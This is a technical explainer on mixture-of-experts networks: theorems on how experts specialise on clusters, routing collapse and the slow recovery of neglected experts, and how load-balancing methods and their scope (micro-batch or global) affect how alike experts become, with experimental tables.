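The theorem shows that, for this problem, if the number of training examples is proportional to the patch dimension $d$, then with high probability over the random draws the training error is zero and the error on new examples tends to zero as $d$ grows. The experts fall into $K$ groups, each accurate on one cluster, and the router sends nearly every input to the correct group.

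### Why linear experts fail to find an answer they can represent

Linear experts can solve the same problem exactly, apart from the random noise. The router reads the cluster signal, and expert $k$ computes the dot product with $v_k$; the sign of this dot product is the label. But gradient descent does not usually find this solution.

The growth rule suggests a reason. The derivative of a linear function is constant, so under even routing the push on $a_k$ is the same for every cluster and every expert. Starting matches of 0.05 and 0.04, for example, grow to about 0.50 and 0.49. All the experts move towards the sum of the label signals, their differences become small relative to their matches, and the router has little to distinguish them by.

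The measurements by Chen and colleagues fit this explanation, though their paper does not prove that linear experts must fail. The linear experts picked up several label signals each, and some cluster signals. Each cubic expert quickly picked up one label signal and almost nothing of the cluster signals.

Four experts were trained on 1,600 points from four clusters, and the router's choices were plotted for another 1,600. The router's divisions matched the clusters with cubic experts but not with linear experts, which remained too similar.

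A larger experiment used 16,000 training examples, 16,000 test examples, four clusters and eight experts with 16 neurons each. The table gives average test accuracy, over ten runs for the mixtures. The single network has 128 cubic neurons, as many as the whole mixture. Dispatch entropy measures how mixed the clusters are within each expert's inputs. It is 0 if every expert receives examples from only one cluster and about 1.39 if every expert receives examples from all four equally.

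| Maximum strength of misleading signal | Random noise level | Single network | Linear mixture | Its entropy | Cubic mixture | Its entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 79.5% | 93.0% | 1.30 | 99.5% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 72.3% | 88.5% | 1.29 | 98.1% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 72.7% | 95.9% | 1.16 | 99.99% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 68.6% | 93.3% | 1.16 | 98.9% | 0.09 |

The theorem's 87.5% limit applies to the last two rows, where the strengths of the label and misleading signals follow the same distribution. Single networks scored well below that limit, and enlarging the cubic network to 512 neurons lowered its accuracy further.

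The linear mixture did better than its entropy suggests. In the first row it scored 93.0%, compared with 68.7% for a single linear network, so routing helped a great deal even though it did not separate the clusters well. In one run of the linear mixture with 90.6% accuracy, three of the eight experts handled about 94% of the inputs, and each of those three received inputs from all four clusters. The router had learned to respond to label signals, sometimes more strongly than to cluster signals, so it probably divided the inputs in another way that was useful but less accurate. Adding a load-balancing loss changed the linear mixture's accuracy by less than one percentage point in every setting.

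Linear experts can specialise too, as the vowel experts of 1991 did with a single straight decision boundary each. The cubic experts here have the advantage that they can begin to specialise while the router is still sending inputs at random.

The experiments also suggest that something besides the initial draw influences the final division. With eight experts, at least one cluster should lack a matching expert in 38% of draws. If one expert then had to serve two whole clusters, the argument with four inputs implies an overall error of at least 2% in the setting of the third row. Yet the ten runs there averaged 99.99% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, so in some runs an expert probably learned a different cluster from the one its initial weights favoured. This is possible because each expert has 16 neurons, and neurons other than those behind its initial preference can learn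 a new label signal once the router sends the expert suitable inputs.

In one run with perfect accuracy, four experts each received one cluster of about 4,000 inputs, and the other four received none. In the proof, however, experts that favour the same cluster receive nearly equal shares. The proof covers only a limited period of training, so the shares may become uneven later.

### Images and languages

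Chen and colleagues also tested whether clusters matter in data they had not constructed from separate signals. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. One task was to name the class. The other was to decide whether an image had been rotated by 30 degrees, so the classes could serve as clusters that do not reveal the answer. Each mixture had four experts of the same design as the single network.

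| Network design | Naming the class, single | Naming the class, mixture | Detecting rotation, single | Detecting rotation, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.7% | 80.3% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 92.2% | 85.8% | 89.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.5% | 95.3% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

The mixtures helped only on the rotation task. Their extra weights cannot fully explain this, since the mixtures did no better at naming the class. But the tasks differ in more than cluster structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that structure.

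A third test had the networks classify short texts in English, French and Russian as positive or negative, after a pretrained language model had converted each text into a vector. Accuracy rose from 74.1% with a single network to 76.2% with four experts, although nobody had labelled the languages for the router. One expert received 80% of the English texts and almost nothing else. The main French expert received only 59% of the French texts and the main Russian expert only 52% of the Russian ones, while the fourth expert handled much of the remainder of both. The vectors already formed a cluster for each language, so the router did not have to discover the languages from raw text.

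### Clusters that hide each other's signals

Classification requires only the correct sign. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, proved a related result for regression, where the network must predict a number. The inputs of cluster $c$ are Gaussian around a centre in direction $v_c$, and the target is

$$y = f_c(w_c \cdot x) + s_c\, g(w_g \cdot x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \sum_c s_c = 0$$

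Each cluster has a local task $f_c$, which depends on the input only through its component along $w_c$. All clusters may also contain a global task $g$, multiplied by coefficients that sum to zero. With two clusters, $g$ is added in one and subtracted in the other.

The proof measures the difficulty of a task by its information exponent. We can generally write a function of a Gaussian number $z$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin with the constant 1, $z$, $z^2 - 1$ and $z^3 - 3z$. The information exponent is the lowest degree among the polynomials in that sum. The function $z^3 - 3z$ has exponent 3, but $z^3$ has exponent 1 because it equals $(z^3 - 3z) + 3z$.

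A higher exponent makes the useful direction harder to find. For exponent $k$, a neuron whose overlap with that direction is $m$ gets a push towards it of roughly $m^{k-1}$. In 100 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has an overlap of about 0.1, so the push is about 1 for exponent 1 but 0.01 for exponent 3. Ordinary training on one example at a time needs on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples in $d$ dimensions.

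A single network misses the global task because its neurons turn towards the local tasks first. At the start, each neuron responds almost equally to the global task in all the clusters, so the positive and negative contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. The remainder is smaller by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as if the exponent were $k + 1$. The contributions from the local tasks do not cancel. Because each neuron's weight vector has a fixed length, its growing overlap with a local direction then suppresses its small overlap with $w_g$.

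Kawata and colleagues prove this for a family of examples with exponents of at least 5. No neuron's overlap with $w_g$ rises above the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, however long training lasts and even if the number of neurons grows as any fixed power of $d$. Training does not find the global task, although the network could represent it.

The growth equations in this proof treat each neuron separately, so a neuron's growth does not depend on how much error the other neurons have already removed. Under an ordinary squared-error loss, the gradient from a local task would shrink once the network had fitted that task. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that training with squared-error loss would eventually reveal the global task.

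### Four phases, with the experts drawn twice

Kawata and colleagues show that a mixture can learn both kinds of task, but they divide training into phases to make the analysis possible.

1. *Exploration.* Only the experts' first layers train, for about $d^{k-1}$ steps. As in the classification theorem, the strongest initial overlap wins, and one neuron in each expert develops a substantial overlap with one local task.
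2. *Router learning.* The experts stay fixed while the router takes one gradient step on a batch of about $d$ examples. For each cluster, this raises the score of a well-matched expert above zero and lowers the scores of experts that favour other clusters below zero.
3. *Expert learning.* The training program draws the experts' weights again at random and trains their first layers with the router fixed. Each expert now receives essentially only its own cluster, so the global task no longer cancels and the expert can learn both directions.
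4. *Fitting the outputs.* The directions stay fixed, and a convex optimisation, which has no misleading local minima, fits the last layer of each expert.

The first two phases use top-1 routing with softmax weights, while the last two run every expert whose score is at least zero. The number of experts that favour a cluster varies with the initial draw, so a fixed top-k rule could include an expert from another cluster or leave out one that should run.

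Redrawing the experts' weights keeps their early learning of local tasks from interfering with the global task, though Kawata and colleagues say this step is not strictly necessary. It also separates two roles that a network's initial weights usually play together. The first draw determines which expert receives which cluster, and the router preserves this assignment after training discards the first weights. The second draw affects only how each expert learns what it receives.

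The final prediction error falls below any chosen level with probability at least 0.99 over the data and the initial weights. For a fixed level of error, the number of examples needed is of order $d^{k-1}$ up to logarithmic factors, about the same as for a single task without interference. The clusters can also be harder to detect than in the classification problem, because the distance from the origin to a cluster's centre grows only like a power of $\log d$, while the noise in an input has length about $\sqrt{d}$.

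An experiment with two clusters, 200 dimensions and eight experts followed the predicted sequence. The experts first developed different overlaps with the local tasks, the router then learned to separate the clusters, and the redrawn experts learned both the local and the global directions. The experiment does not match the theorem exactly, because its tasks have exponent 3, whereas the main assumptions require an even exponent, and the router took 300 steps instead of one. The first phase took 3.5 million steps and the third 10 million, which suggests that training finds such directions slowly even in a small problem.

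### Joint training, with the experts ahead of the router

Training the experts and the router in separate phases leaves open whether the same order would arise if both trained throughout. Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, studied joint training with soft routing. Each expert has its own sigmoid gate, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \pi(v_i \cdot x)\; \sigma(w_i \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = z^3 - 3z$$

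Here $v_i$ is the router row of expert $i$, $w_i$ is its weight vector, and both have length one. The gates $\pi$ need not sum to one, so raising one expert's gate does not lower another's, whereas under softmax it would.

The inputs are Gaussian and have no clusters. The targets come from a "teacher" of the same design with $m^*$ experts, whose router rows and expert vectors are all at right angles to one another. The "student" has more experts than the teacher by a logarithmic factor. The proof applies to gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps and unlimited data.

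Let $a$ be the overlap between a student expert and a teacher expert, and $b$ the overlap between their router rows. Near the start, both are small and grow approximately as

$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto a^2, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \propto a^3$$

If $a$ is 0.05, the two right-hand sides are 0.0025 and 0.000125, so, ignoring the constants in the equations, the expert's overlap initially grows much faster than the router's. The expert's early growth doesn't depend on whether its gate is right, because a sigmoid gate averages one half over all inputs, whichever direction it reads. The router's growth does depend on the expert's overlap, so the router catches up quickly once that overlap is large.

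The random initialisation determines which student expert learns which teacher expert, and in what order. The student first recovers the teacher expert in the pair with the largest initial overlap, then the one in the pair with the largest initial overlap among the remaining experts, and so on. Each matched expert and its router row reach overlaps above 0.9 while the later pairs remain close to their small starting overlaps. The whole sequence takes time of order $\sqrt{d}$. Liao and Kyrillidis observed this order with 25 student experts and 5 teacher experts in 1,000 dimensions, where the router's overlaps followed the experts' overlaps upwards.

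In this setting, the experts learn before the router does, even though both train from the start. The same is true in the classification theorem, though partly because the experts' gradients are rescaled. Neither result proves that this order holds for a softmax router that runs several experts at once.

Joint training alone does not solve the problem. Twenty student experts in the experiment have no counterpart in the teacher. These unused experts cannot shrink their output to zero, because all weight vectors keep length one. Under Liao and Kyrillidis's approximation of the loss, each unused expert adds about as much squared error as one teacher expert contributes to the target. With 20 unused experts and 5 teacher experts, the loss would be about four times that of a network that always outputs zero, even though the student has found all the right directions.

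A pruning step removes these experts. At each turn, it removes the expert whose removal lowers the loss most, and stops when no removal would lower the loss. Liao and Kyrillidis prove that pruning within a certain period after the last match leaves exactly the matched experts. Further training of the smaller network then reduces the remaining error exponentially towards zero.

The theorem also requires the input dimension $d$ to be much larger than the number of experts $m$. One condition in the proof is that $d$ exceeds a constant times $m^4$, with further factors that depend on the permitted probability of failure. For 25 experts, $m^4$ is about 390,000, far more than the 1,000 dimensions in the experiment. The behaviour may therefore occur more generally, but the proof doesn't guarantee it at ordinary sizes.

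### What the theorems share and what they leave out

| | Chen and colleagues | Kawata and colleagues | Liao and Kyrillidis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Top-1 with random noise and softmax weights | Top-1, then all experts with scores of at least zero | All experts, each with its own sigmoid gate |
| Training | Joint, though the router hardly moves at first | Four phases, with experts redrawn before the third | Joint, followed by pruning and fine-tuning |
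| Data | Separate label and cluster signals at right angles | Gaussian clusters with local tasks and a cancelling global task | Gaussian inputs, with targets from a matching teacher |
| Role of the initial draw | Decides which cluster each expert learns first | Decides the assignment, which the router preserves | Decides the assignment and its order |
| Guarantee | Error on new examples tends to zero | Error falls below any chosen level | All teacher experts found, then zero loss after pruning and fine-tuning |

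In all three proofs, separate random weights give each expert a slight preference, and a nonlinear response enlarges it before the router can sort the inputs. This requires the experts to be drawn independently. Exact copies would all have the same strongest initial overlap, so they would probably all turn towards the same cluster during exploration. Kawata and colleagues suggest that upcycling networks already trained on different domains could shorten the exploration phase, because the router would have differences to learn from immediately.

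Each theorem analyses a single mixture layer with a fixed distribution of inputs, so none covers a deep Transformer. They also don't cover the usual setup, where a softmax router selects a fixed number of experts, such as 6 or 16, from hundreds for each token. The proofs leave out the load-balancing losses that most training recipes use.

The assumptions about data are harder to remove. Each problem has a correct division built into it, with orthogonal or nearly orthogonal signals or tasks, and the student has enough experts to cover every part. A token of ordinary text can belong to several categories at once, such as a French word, a legal term and the end of a sentence. The theorems do not predict which of these categories the experts would specialise in.

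## Collapse, redundancy and the effect of load balancing

The theorems guarantee an expert for every part of the problem, but ordinary training can end in routing collapse or redundancy. Routing collapse occurs when the router favours experts that gain an early lead, leaving the others with too few inputs to learn from. Redundancy occurs when the router uses the experts evenly but they never become different.

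Engineers usually track a measure of expert load during training. A common one is the maximum violation, which is the busiest expert's load divided by the average load, minus one. The table shows it for invented counts from 1,000 tokens of computer code and 1,000 of prose, with four experts and top-1 routing.

| Outcome | Code tokens per expert | Prose tokens per expert | Total per expert | Maximum violation |
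|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 970, 10, 10, 10 | 970, 10, 10, 10 | 1,940, 20, 20, 20 | 2.88 |
| Redundancy | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 500 each | 0 |
| Division of labour | 480, 480, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 480, 480 | 500 each | 0 |

The statistic detects collapse, but it gives redundancy and a division of labour the same perfect score because it adds code and prose together before comparing the experts. Counting code and prose separately distinguishes these two rows, but the counts can still mislead. Experts that share code and prose evenly might differ in some other way, for instance if one handles punctuation and another verbs. And experts 1 and 2 in the last row might compute the same function. Detecting redundancy therefore requires testing what the experts do.

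One such test removes experts from a trained model. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the most heavily weighted of the eight experts that OLMoE runs on each token, one layer at a time. In the five layers tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight raised perplexity by less than 9% on average. In layer 15, removing two raised it by about 17% and removing seven by about 54%. The small effect in the early layers could mean that the experts there are highly redundant or that they contribute little. Removing a single expert changed the hidden state 41 times as much in layer 15 as in layer 0.

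### Why a neglected expert returns slowly

Under soft routing, an expert with a routing weight of 0.01 receives 1% of the update it would get with a weight of 1, so it improves slowly. The router is also slow to send it more inputs, even when that would lower the loss.

Take two experts, and let $p$ be the routing weight of the neglected one. Let $a$ be its advantage, the rate at which the loss falls as weight moves to it from the other expert. Gradient descent raises the neglected expert's score at the rate $p(1-p)a$ and lowers the other's at the same rate. The routing weight then changes at $p(1-p)$ times the rate of the score difference, which gives

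$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\,p^2(1-p)^2\,a$$

At $p = 0.5$ the weight grows at the rate $0.125a$. At $p = 0.01$ the rate is about 640 times smaller.

Xu and colleagues derive the same effect for any number of experts from the softmax Jacobian, $J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, which contains the derivatives of the routing weights with respect to the scores. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the routing weights, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the scores is $Jg$. Gradient descent therefore changes the scores at rate $-Jg$, and multiplying by $J$ again gives the rate of change of the weights, $dp/dt = -J^2 g$. A neglected expert's row of $J$ is nearly zero.

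With three or more experts, the neglected expert $j$ can also gain or lose weight because its rivals' scores change:

$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} = p_j(1-p_j)^2\Big[\Lambda + p_j\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq j} w_k^2\Big)\Delta\Big], \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{k \neq j} w_k^2\,(g_k - \bar g)$$

Here $w_k$ is rival $k$'s share of the rivals' total weight, and $\bar g$ is the average of the rivals' slopes, weighted by $w_k$. The advantage $\Delta = \bar g - g_j$ is that average minus the neglected expert's slope. The term $\Lambda$ depends only on the rivals.

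Suppose two rivals have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss has slope 1 in the larger weight and 0 in the smaller, so moving weight from the larger to the smaller would reduce it. Then $\Lambda = 0.64 \times 0.2 - 0.04 \times 0.8 = 0.096$. The leader's score is falling, which frees weight for the other experts, so the neglected expert's weight grows by nearly 10% per unit of time even if its own score does not change. If the slopes are swapped, so that the leader is the better rival, $\Lambda$ is −0.096. A neglected expert with a weight of 0.01 then keeps losing weight unless its advantage exceeds 5.7, although the rivals' slopes differ by only 1.

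A neglected expert's recovery time depends on how the term in square brackets behaves when $p_j$ is small. If the term stays near a positive constant, the recovery time grows with the logarithm of $1/p_j$. If it shrinks in proportion to $p_j^{\alpha}$, the recovery time grows as $p_j^{-\alpha}$. The table gives the time to reach a weight of 0.05 in two cases.

| Starting weight | Bracket constant at 1 (logarithmic) | Two experts with an advantage of 1 (power law) |
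|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 494 |
| 0.0001 | 6.3 | 4,996 |

In Xu and colleagues' theorem for a single target, every expert keeps some weight as long as the experts learn, but the router can still concentrate nearly all its weight on a few experts for a long time while the error shrinks. The error is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t/n}$, where $\eta$ is the experts' learning rate relative to the router's and $n$ is the number of experts. With eight experts and $\eta = 0.01$, this bound takes 800 time units to fall by a factor of $e$.

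The theorem does not guarantee the neglected expert a useful share, because nothing increases its weight again once the error is gone. The model also gives every expert some weight from the start. An expert that top-k selection excludes before softmax has zero weight and can return only if something else changes, such as the other router rows or the hidden states.

### Recovery in small Transformers

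Xu and colleagues tested whether little-used experts could recover in a six-layer Transformer with eight experts per layer and top-2 routing, trained on news articles without load balancing. After about 30,000 steps, they held down the routing weight of one such expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps. They then set its average weight to a chosen value and let training continue for another 1,024 steps. An expert counted as recovered if its average weight was at least 5% (an equal share would be 12.5%) at two successive checks, 64 steps apart.

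They also repeated every run from the same state and with the same data, but without one training signal. They picked the class of articles on which the neglected expert had its highest average weight. For those articles, they replaced the gradients of that expert's router row and the most-used rival's row with the average of the two.

| Starting weight | Recovered, normal training | Recovered, signal removed |
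|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 2% | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 4% | 85.9% | 81.3% |

Recovery took an average of 796 steps in normal training, counting unrecovered experts as 1,024 steps. Removing the signal added 44 steps, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 58 over 16 seeds. In a version that limited how many tokens each expert could accept, recovery took an average of 811 steps, and removing the signal added 59, with an interval of 40 to 81 over eight seeds.

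The comparison supports the idea that a little-used expert recovers partly through the inputs it suits best, but most of the recovery did not depend on this signal. Xu and colleagues chose the time measure after seeing the results, and they did not test removing an equally large but unrelated part of the gradient. The runs also don't distinguish logarithmic from power-law recovery, since both predict that a smaller starting weight means a longer wait. These experts had already trained for 30,000 steps before the suppression, and an expert suppressed from the start would be less useful. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes an image-generating model in which the less-used expert of one layer rose from no use to 1.4% at step 1,650, then quickly fell back to zero.

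### Two ways to even out the load

Most training recipes do not wait for neglected experts to recover by themselves. The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, which adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

As before, $f_i$ is the fraction of assignments in the batch that go to expert $i$. $P_i$ is expert $i$'s average routing weight over the batch, from a softmax over all $N$ experts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction $f_i$ comes from counting, so it has no useful slope. The gradient passes through $P_i$ instead, and $f_i$ determines its size. For one token in a batch of $B$ tokens, the slope of the penalty with respect to the score of expert $j$ is

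$$\frac{\lambda N}{B}\; p_j\Big(f_j - \sum_i f_i\, p_i\Big)$$

Gradient descent therefore lowers the scores of busy experts and raises those of idle ones. The penalty depends on loads and routing weights but not on expert outputs, so it can be the same whether the experts are redundant or divide the labour.

The factor $p_j$ also makes the penalty better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. Suppose one of four experts has a routing weight of 0.97 on every token and the others have 0.01 each, so that top-1 routing sends every token to the first. Ignoring the constant factor, the penalty lowers that expert's score at a rate of 0.029 and raises each of the others at 0.010. If the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0001, both rates are about a hundred times smaller.

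Bias adjustment, also called loss-free balancing, uses no gradient. Ahrac and colleagues write it as

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + b_i, \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1N - f_i\Big)$$

The router selects experts by the adjusted scores $\tilde z_i$ but computes their routing weights from the original scores $z_i$. The bias of an underused expert rises by the same amount $\gamma$ at every step, however small its routing weight is. If $\gamma$ is 0.001 and an expert's score falls 0.5 short of selection, the expert starts receiving tokens after about 500 steps, provided the other biases don't change. The rule can therefore return tokens to an expert that was receiving none under top-k selection.

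### What balancing protects

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for load balancing. Balancing keeps every expert training, so that a few dominant experts do not leave the remaining weights unused, and it keeps the hardware busy. Large models place their experts on different chips, and each layer has to wait for the slowest chip. If eight chips hold one expert each and one expert receives half the tokens, its chip has four times an even share of the work, and the others sit idle until it finishes.

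Load can be very uneven without a balancing penalty. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite with and without the auxiliary load-balancing loss. The busiest expert's load settled at about 3.5 times the average with the loss and 7.1 times without it (maximum violations of 2.48 and 6.14).

The two purposes do not always require the same degree of balance. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* points out that a model may need uneven specialisation even though the hardware runs best with even loads. If 80% of the training text is English and the experts divide the work by language, several experts must share the English text for the loads to be even. A strong penalty can then work against the task loss.

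Qiu and colleagues reduced the strength of the penalty in a model with 3.4 billion weights. Perplexity was 8.167 at a strength of 0.008, 8.154 at 0.004 and 8.159 at 0.001. They attribute the worsening at the weakest setting to uneven use of the experts, but the difference is tiny, and perplexity was still lower than at the strongest setting. These runs don't show how the model would have trained without any balancing.

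### Evidence that balancing makes experts more alike

The drawbacks of balancing are easiest to see on artificial data, where the correct experts are known. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) fitted more experts than the data required. Without a load-balancing penalty, the effective number of experts in use almost exactly matched the true number, and removing the surplus experts hardly affected accuracy. With a strong penalty, the model needed nearly all its fitted experts. The penalty could also make training fail more often within the time allowed, even when the data used all the true experts equally.

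In language models, where the correct experts are unknown, the evidence is less direct. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of about one billion weights from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens. One used the auxiliary loss and the other bias adjustment. They compared the router rows of the 64 experts in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and 0 for rows at right angles.

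| Layer | Mean similarity, auxiliary loss | Mean similarity, bias adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

They attribute the difference to the gradient that the penalty adds to every router row on every token. Hidden states share a common component, so all the rows can accumulate it and become more alike. On this account, the penalty weakens the match between a router row and its expert.

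The measurement is weaker evidence of lost specialisation than it seems. A component shared by all router rows has no effect on routing, so a similarity of 0.63 could mean either that the differences between rows have shrunk or that the shared component has grown. Subtracting the average row before comparing the rows would help distinguish these possibilities.

The shared component may also come from the *z-loss*, a second penalty used in the model with the auxiliary loss. The z-loss keeps scores small by penalising the square of $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$. Its gradient pushes all the scores for a token in the same direction, which gives all the router rows a shared component. The auxiliary loss's pushes on a token's scores sum to zero over the experts, so under plain gradient descent it cannot move the average router row, although AdamW's rescaling can upset this cancellation. The experiment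 doesn't separate the effects of the two penalties.

*Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) measures the similarity between pairs of experts. Most of the redundancy appeared early in training, when hidden states were changing quickly and the balancing loss was most volatile. The proposed explanation is that a nearly even router can switch a token to another expert after a minor change in the input, which leads many experts to train on similar tokens. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

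### Balance within a small batch or across a large one

How much load balancing restricts the experts depends on which tokens are counted together. Large training runs split each batch among many chips, and each chip processes a micro-batch of a few sequences at a time. Most open-source training software has computed the auxiliary loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. A micro-batch often contains only one kind of text, such as code, and the loss then pushes the router to spread those tokens over all the experts.

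Suppose a router with two experts and top-1 routing gives expert 1 a weight of 0.88 on code and 0.12 on prose, and expert 2 the reverse. In a micro-batch of code, expert 1 receives every token, so $N\sum f_i P_i$ is $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$, and a micro-batch of prose gives the same value. Across both micro-batches combined, each expert receives half the tokens and the result is 1, the value for perfectly even use. Calculating the quantity separately for each micro-batch therefore penalises this division of labour, but calculating it across both does not.

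To fix this, Qiu and colleagues add up the expert counts from all the chips before computing the loss. If there are too few chips to process the whole batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts over several rounds. They tested this on models with 64 or 160 selectable experts per layer and top-4 routing. In the table, scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) are percentages, and each pair of values gives the result for narrow balancing first, then wide.

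| Total weights and training tokens | Sequences counted together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion, 400 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 8 → 128, with buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

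Balancing load across more sequences improved all the results in the table. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, balancing across eight sequences instead of two helped more than increasing the number of experts per token from four to six, which requires 50% more expert computation.

Global balancing also changed which inputs the experts received. With micro-batch balancing, the router selected nearly all experts at similar rates on English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Different collections of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, while code relied on almost entirely different ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of specialisation rests mainly on selection frequencies. This analysis shows that experts received different kinds of text, but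 it doesn't show that they computed different functions.

Qiu and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of token variety from that of token number. They computed the balance from a random, micro-batch-sized sample of tokens from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with global balancing (8.038) and lower than with ordinary micro-batches (8.167), so a small sample is enough if it is varied.

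Bias adjustment does not avoid the problem. With this method, the model's perplexity was 8.521 when the counts came from four sequences and 8.080 when they came from 512. In this comparison, the range of text counted mattered more than the choice between a penalty and a bias.

Qiu and colleagues also changed the range of balancing partway through a run of 100,000 steps.

| Balancing during the run | Perplexity |
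|---|---|
| 2 sequences throughout | 7.383 |
| 2 sequences, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2 sequences, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 sequences throughout | 7.199 |
| 512 sequences, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Relaxing the constraint after only a tenth of the run recovered little more than half of the possible improvement, which suggests that the router's choices had already become hard to change. Tightening it halfway through the run removed about 95% of the improvement. This fits the claim that balancing within small batches can undo an existing division of labour among experts, although the table shows perplexity, not how the experts divided the work.

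Global balancing slows training because the load can still be uneven at any given moment. In the largest model, a training step took 1.64 seconds with global balancing, compared with 1.55 with micro-batch balancing. Adding a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the global strength reduced the step to 1.59 seconds, recovering about half the lost time, and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### Why a uniform batch hides the useful direction

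Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of the micro-batch result. Their Proposition 2 writes each hidden state in a batch as $x = \mu + \xi$, where $\mu$ is common to all the tokens and the individual parts $\xi$ average to zero. It uses a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the average routing weights and perfectly even ones. When the scores are small, softmax is nearly linear:

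$$p_i \approx \frac1N + \frac1N\,(z_i - \bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average score over the experts. Averaging over the batch removes the individual parts, so the penalty depends only on $r_i \cdot \mu$. It is close to its minimum when this product is the same for every expert. The router then ignores the shared direction and chooses experts by the individual parts alone.

In a varied batch this is useful, because a strong shared component would otherwise send every token to the same experts. In a micro-batch of code, however, $\mu$ also contains whatever distinguishes code from other text, so the penalty pushes the router to ignore that direction. The next micro-batch, perhaps of prose, pushes it to ignore another. If the router has to treat the experts equally on both the average code token and the average prose token, it cannot use the difference between the two to choose between experts.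 In a mixed batch, it only has to treat the experts equally on the overall average token, so it can still use the difference between code and prose.

The proposition may also be relevant to the router similarities that Ahrac and colleagues measured. Router rows with the same component along $\mu$ would look more alike, but the router could still distinguish individual tokens.

Wang and colleagues compared finished models rather than training new ones to test this explanation of the micro-batch result. In gpt-oss-20b, trained with an auxiliary loss, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not, and the router responded weakly to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, trained with auxiliary-loss-free balancing, showed no such suppression. However, the two models also used different optimisers, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become more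 alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

### Objectives that reward difference

Since load balancing doesn't measure differences between experts, several groups have added objectives that do. Guo and colleagues motivate theirs with a feedback loop in which balancing sends some tokens to experts that don't suit them, so the experts train on overlapping data and become more alike. The router then weights the experts more evenly, which makes their data overlap further.

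They add two terms to the auxiliary loss. The orthogonality loss takes the outputs of the experts selected for the same token and penalises the squared length of each output's projection onto the others. The outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, for example, have a projection of length 0.6 and a penalty of 0.36 in each direction, while outputs at right angles have none. The variance loss rewards each expert for having a routing weight that varies from token to token:

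$$\mathcal{L}_v = -\frac1n \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (s_{ij} - \bar s_j)^2$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the routing weight of expert $j$ on token $i$, $\bar s_j$ is that expert's average weight and $n$ is the number of experts. This need not conflict with even use of the experts, because each expert can have a high weight on some tokens and a low one on others. In the experiments, adding the two terms left the load balance almost unchanged.

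Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models on 6,000 examples for each of 11 benchmarks. The results below are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test.

| Model | GSM8K, auxiliary loss only | GSM8K, both terms added | HumanEval, auxiliary loss only | HumanEval, both terms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 15.7 | 35.0 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 44.8 | 50.9 | 40.2 | 43.6 |
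| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 82.3 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 70.6 |

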